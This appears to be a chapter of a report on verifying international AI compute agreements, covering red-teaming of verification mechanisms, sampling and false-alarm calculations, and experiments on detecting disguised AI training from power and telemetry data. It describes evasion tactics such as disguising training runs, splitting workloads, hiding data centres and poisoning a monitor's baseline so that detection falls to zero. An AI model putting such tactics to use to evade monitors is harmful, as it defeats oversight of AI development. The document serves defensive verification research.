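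A survey of American officials cannot supply Chinese expertise, so the analyst could run parallel panels in the two countries, asking the same question in both languages and having independent translators check that "detect" and "undeclared" mean the same thing in each. The analyst should keep the results separate at first, because experts on each side may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what their own government could hide. Comparing the results would still be useful. If American experts gave a network tap a 70% chance of meeting the standard in a Chinese data centre and Chinese experts gave it 20%, an average of 45% would conceal the most important finding, that the Chinese experts may know a way to defeat the tap.

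## Searching for weaknesses and modelling detection

Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a mechanism could fail. For example, if a Chinese engineer knows how to defeat a network tap, the tap's designers need to find the same attack before an agreement depends on it. Unlike a survey, red teaming produces claims that other people can check, because they can test whether an attack works. But a search that finds nothing may only show that the searchers were not skilled enough. Analysts therefore also calculate how likely a mechanism is to catch a violation when it works as intended.

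### Assess, repair and assess again

Baker and colleagues assessed how a mechanism would perform against a highly motivated state, identified where it would fail, and improved the design. They repeated these steps until further progress would have required a separate research project.

In the first round for power sensors, the Prover might account for a rack's electricity use with a false description of the work. The designers could respond by re-running random parts of the declared work on chips that both sides trust. The Prover might then prepare code and data that pass a partial re-run even though the declaration is false. To prevent this, the Verifier needs a test that recognises such code and data. The procedure stops there because the RAND team lists developing that test as an open research problem.

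Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, including a range of evasion tactics. They still expect that states will probably be able to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip mechanisms until engineers make substantial progress on the open problems. These findings are consistent because a plausible outline still has to be turned into a tested design. The procedure produces a research agenda, and funders should not treat the number of open problems as a feasibility score. The list has three problems for network taps and four for on-chip features, but one of the four, getting new security designs into leading AI chips, could easily take longer than all the work on taps.

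Fixing a weakness can also move it somewhere else. Ansari compares Petrie's metering design, which uses thousands of small security blocks, to a FlexHEG device, which uses a single guard processor. The blocks provide redundancy but are all physically exposed, while the guard processor is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The benefit of redundancy is also limited because identical blocks would share any design flaw.

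Designers are poorly placed to find flaws in their own fixes. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies and entrants in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST could red-team proposals. A cheaper option is to publish an early draft and invite objections. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* took this approach with a verification system for rival states. One objection was that the system fails if a government can build data centres unknown to the Verifier. The author agreed that this was very important but treated it as out of scope, because the solutions seemed more political than technological. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the design is then feasible as part of a regime only if someone else solves the problem of hidden data centres.

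Analysts can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by having two red teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a network tap, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would put the total at 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. If only two flaws had appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 60, with 40 still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are hard for everyone to find, and those are the flaws a state is most likely to exploit.

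### Whose attack it must survive

An assessment also needs an adversary model, a description of who might cheat and with what resources and access. Ansari's April review distinguished commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. In September, Ansari defined twelve possible adversaries by combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the end user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it.

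An adversary's role determines what they can interfere with. A user can send deceptive requests, while a deployer can lie about which model is answering requests. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards that the developer trained into it, but controls on the platform that serves the model may survive.

The favourable readiness ratings hold only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, so Ansari concludes that no inference mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. In the running case, the Chinese state might control both the developer and the deployer, so the United States could not rely on those ratings. However, this conclusion applies only to mechanisms that govern the use of finished models, so it is not evidence that inspectors would miss an undeclared training run.

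Ansari argues that the right standard for hardware is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A seal on a container, for example, does not stop anyone from opening it, but it shows that someone has. This standard is easier to engineer because designers only need to ensure that a state's attack leaves a trace, but inspectors then have to look for the trace in time.

Whether hardware is adequate for verification depends on the adversary. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter a chip. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an adversary, because the counters were made for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. They might be good enough for a domestic rule with cooperative cloud companies, but probably not for a treaty.

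Mathematical proof can sometimes replace part of the search for attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning a Prover cannot get a false claim accepted. The system, which appeared two months after Ansari's September ratings, addresses the case of a deployer who lies about its model. If the theorem applies to the software people actually run, even a state should find it very hard to forge a proof.

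Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the software match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The proof also covers only the replies that the deployer submits, so a state could prove all of them honestly while training an undeclared model on other chips.

### What random checks can find

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring training by checking a random sample of chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine the sampled chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from permitted training runs. Inspectors would need to find only one of the many chips that a large run occupies.

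If a share f of the chips is breaking the rule and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one violator is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In the running case, an undeclared run uses about 32,000 chips for three months. Suppose China's declared data centres contain 3.2 million chips, so the run occupies 1% of them. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), although they check fewer than one chip in 10,000. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips in violation, not the total number of chips, provided the total is much larger than the sample. If the run occupied 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same result.

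The inspectors might not recognise every violation they see. If their test recognises a share s of violations, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ.

With s = 0.5, the chance of detection from 300 checks falls to 78%. The test may also flag innocent users. If it does so in 0.1% of checks, an honest country that undergoes 300 checks has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

| Chips checked | Detection by a perfect test | Detection by a test that recognises half of violations | Chance of a false alarm in an honest country |
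|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

The Verifier can make up for a weak test by checking more chips, but will then raise more false alarms. It could wait for two suspicious results before raising an alarm. With 300 checks, that would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 4%, but the chance of an alarm when there is a violation would be only about 54%. Engineers can calculate these trade-offs, but governments have to choose among them, as they did with the number of test-ban inspections.

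The timing of the checks also matters. If inspectors check 100 chips a month during the undeclared run, a perfect test has a 63% chance of exposing it after one month, 87% after two and 95% after three. If they make all 300 checks at the end, the chance is still 95%, but the model has already been trained.

These calculations assume that the Prover cannot predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose. They also assume that the test's failures are independent from one chip to the next, which is harder to ensure. A test that "recognises half of violations" might have an even chance of recognising each violating chip, as in the table, or it might always recognise half of the known methods of concealment and never recognise the others. In the second case, a Prover who picked a method at random would face about a 48% chance of detection from 300 checks, and no number of checks would raise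 it above 50%. A Prover who knew which methods the test missed could reduce the chance to zero. If a laboratory reports only an average detection rate, readers cannot tell which case applies.

Inspectors could also choose what to check by size. AI Frontiers suggests starting with the jobs that use the most computing power and auditing whether they are capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). This is efficient when the forbidden work is one enormous job, but a Prover who knew the policy could split it into smaller ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, studies how to detect developers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation. Random sampling in proportion to computing power helps against splitting, because a job that uses 1% of the chip-hours has the same chance of selection whether it runs as one piece or a thousand.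 Inspectors may still find a small piece harder to recognise as part of the forbidden work.

### The Prover chooses the route

Checks on declared chips cannot reveal a run on undeclared ones. Shavit's scheme therefore also required monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could amass a large number of untracked chips.

The earlier formula, in which the Prover picks the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, left out the Prover's costs. Let p₁ be the chance of detection in a known data centre, p₂ the chance in a hidden one, C the extra cost of hiding, and L the loss the Prover would suffer if caught. The hidden data centre is the better choice for the Prover when

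C < (p₁ − p₂) × L.

Buying 32,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $1 billion. If the chance of detection is 78% in a known data centre and 30% in a hidden one, a Prover would pay that much to hide the run if getting caught would cost it more than about $2 billion. Being exposed as a treaty violator could easily do more damage than that to a major power, though the damage is hard to express in money. Buildings and electricity would add to the cost of hiding. Any difficulty in obtaining chips secretly would also add to it, so supply-chain controls can help even when they do not directly expose a data centre.

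The Verifier should therefore usually spend any extra money on guarding against the Prover's most attractive route to a violation, even if the money would produce a larger technical improvement elsewhere. If better intelligence raised the chance of finding hidden data centres from 30% to 60%, the Prover's best chance of escaping detection would fall from 70% to 40%.

This assumes that the Prover knows the probabilities. A government may not know how good its rival's intelligence agencies are, and that uncertainty could deter it from using the least protected route. The Verifier could not publish evidence of this advantage without weakening it, so an outside analyst would have trouble including it in a ranking.

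The same problem arises when auditors check private companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides such an audit into checking that the computing auditors can see follows the claimed allocation and checking that no computing takes place outside their view. A company can defeat the audit by deceiving the auditors about either. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs both checks, even one that requires only safety measures, because a company could turn the measures off on hidden chips.

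### Checks that fail together

Several mediocre checks on the same subgoal can amount to a good one. If three checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If all three checks fail for the same reason, the chance of detection is still 50%. If there is an even chance that they share a single cause of failure, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of detection is about 69%, halfway between 50% and the figure for fully independent checks.

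Baker and colleagues designed their regime with such redundancy in mind. They describe six verification layers, each a set of mechanisms that could cover every subgoal if fully implemented. One is on-chip, two are off-chip (network taps and sensors), and three are personnel-based (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems right for the on-chip and whistleblower layers, since a flaw in a chip's circuits would not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project.

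Some layers are more likely to fail together because they depend on the same things. Network taps and power sensors would probably both rely on small clusters of trusted chips to analyse their data, so someone who compromised a cluster might defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the people who know about the violation, so a government could weaken both by selecting a small and very loyal team. If six layers each had a 50% chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 98%, but analysts need to examine what the layers share before relying on that figure.

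*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that is meant to work without any digital component that both sides must trust. The only components they both have to trust are analog ones that both can inspect. The design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. A reviewer would still have to ask whether the repeated computations could all produce the same error, for example because they started from the same falsified record.

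Redundant checks help only with the subgoal they cover, so the analyst should first estimate the combined strength of the checks on each subgoal, allowing for shared failures, and then look for the weakest subgoal. Adding up the strengths of all the checks would greatly overrate a regime that has six ways to count declared chips but no way to find undeclared ones.

### An audit of how companies divide their compute

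*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the reports. This is meant to let a company prove that it has moved computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. The proposal shows how the problems of sampling and hidden computing arise in a system that companies could start building now.

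Each company would log every job, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals perhaps every two weeks. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of computing capacity goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

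Each report would also describe, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing each used. If 5% of the computing in this category actually went to capabilities work, 30 selections would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time. If readers recognised only half of such projects from their descriptions, the chance of catching at least one would be 53% in one report and 95% over four. This again assumes that readers' chances of recognising each mislabelled project are independent. If the company has one convincing cover story, readers who believe it in the first report will probably believe it in the fourth.

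Dean and Larsen identify seven attacks on their system. They worry most that a company will use computing that doesn't appear in its records or misclassify capabilities work. Either could happen without deliberate deception, because staff under pressure to reduce the reported figure may interpret the rules favourably. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. The threat of liability might lead executives and boards to investigate their own staff before signing.

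Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong reason to cheat, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured audit error. It covers only the attacks they considered, so another team should look for attacks they missed before anyone relies on it. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

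Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what it is a percentage of and what rule the audit is checking. Dean and Larsen discuss limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing. An error of 6% of the company's total computing would let a company that reported 15% actually use 21%, which is 40% more than the limit, but an error of 6% of the reported figure would allow only 15.9%.

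The difference is even greater for a limit on individual training runs. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has about 2.2 billion chip-hours in three months. An error of 6% of that total would be about 130 million chip-hours, enough for nearly two training runs of 10²⁶ operations. If the error were instead 6% of a reported 15%, it would be about 20 million chip-hours, less than a third of one such run. An audit could therefore show that a company had greatly reduced its capabilities research without ruling out a forbidden training run.

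*A system overview* similarly expects that verifying only totals, such as the size of a training run or the division of computing between training and inference, will not be enough. Dean and Larsen publish totals too, but their auditors would have the records of individual jobs behind those totals. The remaining difficulty is checking that the records are honest and complete. Company auditors can do this more easily than foreign inspectors could, because the government can compel disclosure and punish lies, whereas in the running case the government may be helping the company to deceive.

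### When pessimism helps

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, uses pessimistic assumptions to make its conclusions robust. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need verification as well as large ones. It also assumes that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that developers get much more capability from the same computing power. Finally, it assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret, and that treaties may have to govern even this use in detail.

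On these assumptions, the Oxford researchers find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although verifying some would require major investment. They also find that states could not easily verify detailed rules for AI in mobile devices used for sensitive purposes, especially weapons, and that near-term research and policy action could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

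| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

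The running case belongs with the regulation of data centres, so the relevant change is from "no" to "yes". The Oxford researchers describe one way to achieve this, in which states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. RAND's approach differs mainly in scope. Baker and colleagues also assume a determined state, but they consider only the use of thousands of chips for months. The Oxford researchers' task is harder because they assume decentralised training, which greatly increases the number of places to check.

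Pessimistic assumptions make a positive conclusion stronger. If a system would work when training is decentralised and the Prover is hiding military secrets, it should also work when training is concentrated and less secret. But a system that fails under the harshest conditions may still work under more likely ones, so an analyst who tests only the harshest case can reject a useful system. Seferis and Fist used what they considered realistic assumptions about cloud providers and judged that detecting split workloads was likely feasible. Their finding is useful evidence for a domestic rule with cooperative providers, even if the method would fail against providers helping a state to cheat.

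A system designed for the harshest conditions may cost more and require more intrusion than governments would accept in an easier situation, so it is not necessarily the best choice even if it works. The Oxford conclusion about data centres also assumes a serious effort over several years, which is optimistic about political will, although its assumptions about technology and secrecy are pessimistic.

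How much is lost by rejecting an imperfect mechanism depends on the alternative. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Like IFP, he thinks a treaty now might well require shutting down data centres, but he adds that better tools would let them reopen. If he is right, a tool that let some of them reopen safely could be valuable even if it could not support every kind of rule.

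An imperfect mechanism may also need to work only for a limited time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers restrictions that would make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around them, if they could at all. Putting the restrictions in place might also take about a year, so governments would have about two years to prepare something more robust before the first workaround appeared. A reviewer who required permanent resistance to attack would reject the restrictions, and governments would lose that time. But the guess assumes AI systems are not rapidly speeding up research. If AI systems could find a workaround in a month, the restrictions would probably fail before governments had anything to replace them.

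## Prototypes, measurements and pilot programmes

In April 2026 Ansari pointed out two gaps in the evidence on recognising AI training from measurements such as power draw. Nobody had systematically tested the detectors against operators who disguise their work, and no published study gave a false alarm rate for power-based detection. By late November, researchers had published figures for both, but these hold only for the hardware and disguises tested.

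### A ladder of tests

How much an analyst can conclude depends on the kind of test. The table lists five kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest to arrange.

| Test | Set-up | What success allows an analyst to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One sensor, chip feature or program on a bench | The signal exists and the basic method can work |
| Integrated prototype | Sensors, analysis and tamper-proof records working together | The parts are compatible, and their combined cost and error rate are known |
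| Realistic data centre | The prototype running for months beside thousands of chips that do ordinary work | Staff can operate it, and honest work rarely sets it off |
| Independent adversarial test | Attackers who did not design the system and have time, money and full documentation | It withstands attackers of about that strength |
| Pilot between distrustful parties | Two governments or rival companies running it at each other's sites | Both sides accept the intrusion and can settle disputes about the results |

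Developers can take these steps in a different order. Attacking a component on a bench costs little, so it makes sense to do it before paying for the rest of the system. If no skilled attacker has examined a mechanism, a pilot would mostly show that the two governments have good relations, not that the mechanism can withstand an attack. Readiness scales tend to give credit for the first three steps, since a product can reach the top grade without being tested against a hostile owner.

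### Where the 95% comes from

Ansari rates workload classification as deployable in cooperative settings, relying on a reported 95% accuracy at identifying AI training. Ansari took the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits it to *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022).

Weiss and colleagues used records from a research supercomputer at MIT. For each job, the computer's monitoring software had logged seven readings from every AI chip, including its temperature, memory use and power draw. The 3,430 labelled jobs produced 19,481 recordings because some jobs used several chips. The classifier had to identify which neural network a job was running from a recording, and the best versions were right more than 95% of the time.

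All the labelled jobs were AI training. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team created them by running ten common types of neural network, in 26 variants, on Nvidia V100 chips. The data included no finished models serving users and no scientific computing such as weather simulations. A program that labelled every job "training" without using the readings would therefore have been right every time. The 95% measures how well a classifier can tell one network from another, not how well it can tell training from permitted work.

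The meaning changed as reviewers restated the result. Heim and colleagues used an ambiguous phrase, describing classifiers "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures", and warned that the findings might not apply to frontier AI in commercial use. Ansari wrote that the classifiers identified AI training across ten architectures, an error that reading more reviews would not have corrected.

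The setting was also fully cooperative, since the researchers ran the jobs, trusted the readings and had no reason to disguise anything. They also seem to have divided the data into training and test sets by recording rather than by job. Jobs averaged nearly six recordings each, so recordings from the same job could appear in both sets, which would have made the test easier. None of this was a problem for their purpose of helping computing centres run more efficiently.

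### What 95% would mean for a Verifier

Suppose a classifier recognised 95% of prohibited training and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted work. If 10 of 10,000 workloads were violations, it would flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 permitted workloads, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

In general, if π is the share of workloads that are violations, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

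P(violation | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

| Share of workloads that are violations | 5% false alarm rate | 0.5% false alarm rate | 0.05% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |

The detection rate is 95% throughout the table. Raising it to 100% would barely help, since the chance that an alarm was genuine in the bottom left cell would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. When violations are rare, engineers can make alarms far more reliable by reducing false alarms than by raising the detection rate. A single accuracy figure does not show this. In the example with 10 violations, a device that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

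Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. If the false alarm rate is 5% and 0.1% of workloads are violations, a second alarm about the same workload would raise the chance of a violation to 27%, and a third to 87%. But a permitted workload that resembles training will probably still resemble it when retested, so a Verifier would do better to follow an alarm with a different kind of check.

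### Tests against disguised training

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed robustness to deception as an unsolved problem for workload classification. Several teams have since tried to deceive their own detectors.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected more than 100 chip-hours of readings from Nvidia's management software on nine types of chip. Their workloads included inference and non-AI computing, so their classifier, unlike Weiss and colleagues', had to distinguish training from other workloads. It did so with 98.2% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The readings also come from the Prover's own machine, where a state might falsify them.

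Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current sensor to the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on model families it had not encountered. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when they diluted low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. A second test, which looks for the moment when training updates the model, raised detection to at least 98%. This disguise probably matters less in the running case than for a rule about fine-tuning, because a developer could not easily train a frontier model from scratch this way.

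Both teams taught their classifiers with examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, in which the Verifier records permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had rated a version of this idea High in 2024, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment testing it with sensors outside the chip.

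The experiment used one H200 chip, a small language model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular, padding it and limiting the chip's power. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. During a day of continuous monitoring, it also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

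The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, nearly all of which the chip spent idle. It raised none during the 28 minutes when the chip was generating replies, but that period is so short that the true rate for such work could still be as high as six an hour. Even the rate measured on the idle chip, one false alarm every 8.35 hours, would be a problem at scale, because 32,000 idle chips would raise about 3,800 an hour. A Verifier could wait until many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors. But a routine software update installed on every chip at once might also set off that many.

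Kimpson also found that adding training to the Verifier's recordings of permitted work can stop the monitor from detecting training later. The Verifier needs one set of recordings to teach the monitor what is normal and a second to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the second set would exceed it. If training makes up about 5% of that set, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings reduced detection of the best-disguised run from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the Verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

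Testing the monitor with an ordinary training run would not have exposed the sabotage, because the sabotaged monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. Inspectors would have to control the original recordings and then test the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles permitted work. This makes the mechanism more intrusive than one might expect of a sensor on a cable. A Prover that serves many models would also have to let inspectors record each one.

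### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a sensor on every chip could require millions of devices. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect AI training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at the same pace.

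A simple detector looks for a peak at one frequency, but the pace of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts. It splits the recording into short pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the path through them that best fits a slowly changing rhythm. Varying the amount of work in each cycle hid training from the simple detectors in 88% of five-minute observations, without slowing it down. Only an extreme version of this disguise worked against the new method, and it hid training in at most 73% of observations.

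Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs that used the extreme disguise. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. If that held for the running case, 32,000 chips would take between six and eleven months to do three months' work, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover the training.

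However, the power data came from a simulation. The training run used 90% of the simulated hardware's peak power, so the results provide little evidence about a run that occupies a small part of a data centre. The 87% figure was for a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day-long observation. For 100 honest data centres, that is about 36 false alarms a year, whereas the earlier example of a survey question set a limit of one.

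| Study | Hardware and sample | Result | Attempts to deceive the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | V100 chips; 3,430 training jobs | Over 95% accuracy at naming the network | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip; over 100 chip-hours | 98.2% accuracy at recognising training | Detection fell to 43% against the best disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 with a current sensor; five-second recordings | 97% accuracy at recognising training | Detection fell to 48–88%; a second test restored it to at least 98% |
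| Kimpson | One H200; 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Five disguises, none adapted to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Eight strategies; at least 87% detected over a day against the best |

The two physical experiments with current sensors are component tests. They include attacks, but the researchers designed the attacks on their own detectors.

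### Mechanisms with less to show

Re-running declared work has promising software but less experimental support. Two chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers and may add them in different orders. A computer using standard double precision calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. A Verifier must therefore tolerate small differences, and a Prover might hide a change within that tolerance. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) offers a method for checking results that vary in this way, with open-source code that other teams can attack. A convincing test for the running case would use segments of a large training run and report the natural variation between honest re-runs and the largest change a dishonest Prover could conceal.

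Re-running segments could take little computing. If 1% of segments were false, 300 random re-runs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with random checks on chips. In a run of 100,000 equal segments, those re-runs would use 0.3% of the original computing. Scher and Thiergart judged partial re-running likely to be effective. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that regulators still rely on self-reported training compute because no technical method of verifying training exists.

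Network taps would record the data needed to re-run a calculation. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the Prover keeps the data that passed between chips and gives the Verifier commitments to it, which work like digital fingerprints. The Verifier can later demand a random part of the data, check it against the fingerprints and repeat the calculation in a secure facility. The Prover cannot rewrite the data after learning which part the Verifier wants. To test this, engineers would need to show that a tap can record traffic on a busy AI network without dropping data, and that the Prover cannot route traffic around it. No one appears to have published a test of a tap on a working AI cluster whose operator was trying to cheat.

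For chip location checks, the reviews rely on a feasibility study. A trial on ordinary networks would measure the method's precision in practice, which is limited because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest route. For example, if a chip 100 kilometres away took two milliseconds to answer, the Verifier could conclude only that it was within 300 kilometres. A laboratory attack would still be needed to test whether a state could extract the chip's secret key.

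Confidential computing is further along, because Nvidia already sells it on its H100 and Blackwell chips and companies can measure how much it slows a particular job. To assess it for a treaty, analysts need to know how long a government laboratory with physical access to the chip would take to forge a certificate, and what traces the forgery would leave.

On-chip meters and FlexHEG devices had not reached even the component stage when Ansari reviewed them in April. More results may follow soon. According to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, re-computation, physical sensors and related methods. Personnel-based mechanisms will remain difficult to test, because an exercise cannot reproduce the risk of prison that a real whistleblower may face.

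### When a result carries over

Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using new recordings from the same model of chip but with different workloads, sampling rate and filtering. The first, built without examples of disguised training, missed the best-disguised run entirely. The second, built with such examples, caught that run but also classified the chip as training in every recording where it was reading prompts. A Verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers alone which of these failures would occur.

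Results can fail to carry over even from one day to the next. When Kimpson used a few minutes of a single run as the record of permitted work, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved this but required more visits by inspectors.

Rahman and Tajdari provide the best evidence that a method can work across different chips, since their nine chip types span three generations. Larger clusters raise other problems. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation that the equipment between the chips and the meter does not alter the changes in power. Data centre operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem, and they may unintentionally remove the signal if they install batteries to smooth them. The method also depends on chips training in step. Baker and colleagues note the growing success of training spread over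 many smaller clusters, which might produce a weaker rhythm in power use at any one site, or none.

An analyst should be equally careful about generalising from failures. Gargiulo and Kulp's first test did poorly against diluted training, but their second, which used the same sensor, worked. Simple frequency detectors were easy to fool, but a better analysis of the same power data was much harder to fool. A failed prototype is evidence against a whole family of mechanisms only if every member shares the cause of the failure. For example, if permitted and prohibited work drew identical current, no analysis of current could tell them apart.

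One failed prototype should change an analyst's mind only a little. As a rough example, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a family contains a workable design and that, if it does, each prototype has a 20% chance of success. One failure lowers the 50% to 44%, and ten independent failures would lower it to about 10%.

### What a pilot could establish

No pilot of AI verification between the United States and China appears to have taken place. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up verification technology that parties that distrust each other could use. One of their criteria is that preparations should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to pose no serious risk. A small pilot could meet this criterion. For example, each country might let the other install power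 sensors at one data centre that does unclassified commercial work.

On randomly chosen days, the host would secretly run training among the declared work and record the dates in a sealed log. The visitors would report what they detected before anyone opened the log. To show with 95% confidence that the sensors detect at least 80% of such runs, the visitors would have to detect 14 out of 14. If they missed one, they would need to detect 21 out of 22. Both sides could manage this many trials.

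A pilot at two sites could not establish a very low false alarm rate by itself. To show with 95% confidence that honest data centres produce no more than one false alarm per hundred data-centre-years, the sensors would have to run for about 300 data-centre-years without a false alarm, which would take 150 years at two sites. Engineers would need to estimate the rate from recordings at many domestic data centres and use the pilot to check that the foreign sites behave similarly.

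A pilot might also make the sensors seem better at detecting cheating than they are. The host has a reason to keep its best disguise secret, either to use it later or to avoid revealing it to the other side, so the visitors may face only ordinary attacks. Each government would therefore want its own specialists to attack the system privately first. It could then judge the pilot mainly on what a domestic test cannot show, such as whether customs officials let the sensors in, whether the host accepts the data leaving the building, and how long the two sides take to agree on the cause of an alarm.

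## Combining the evidence into a ranking

A negotiator choosing between network taps and inspectors might have a detection rate from a laboratory, a precedent from a missile treaty and a range of readiness dates from a panel of engineers. No formula can combine these as they stand, so analysts usually score each mechanism on a common set of criteria and combine the scores. Scoring organises the evidence and makes disagreements visible. But small changes to the scales or weights can reverse the ranking, so analysts need to explain their choice of scales and weights and test how much it affects the result.

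### Fixing the question and the candidates

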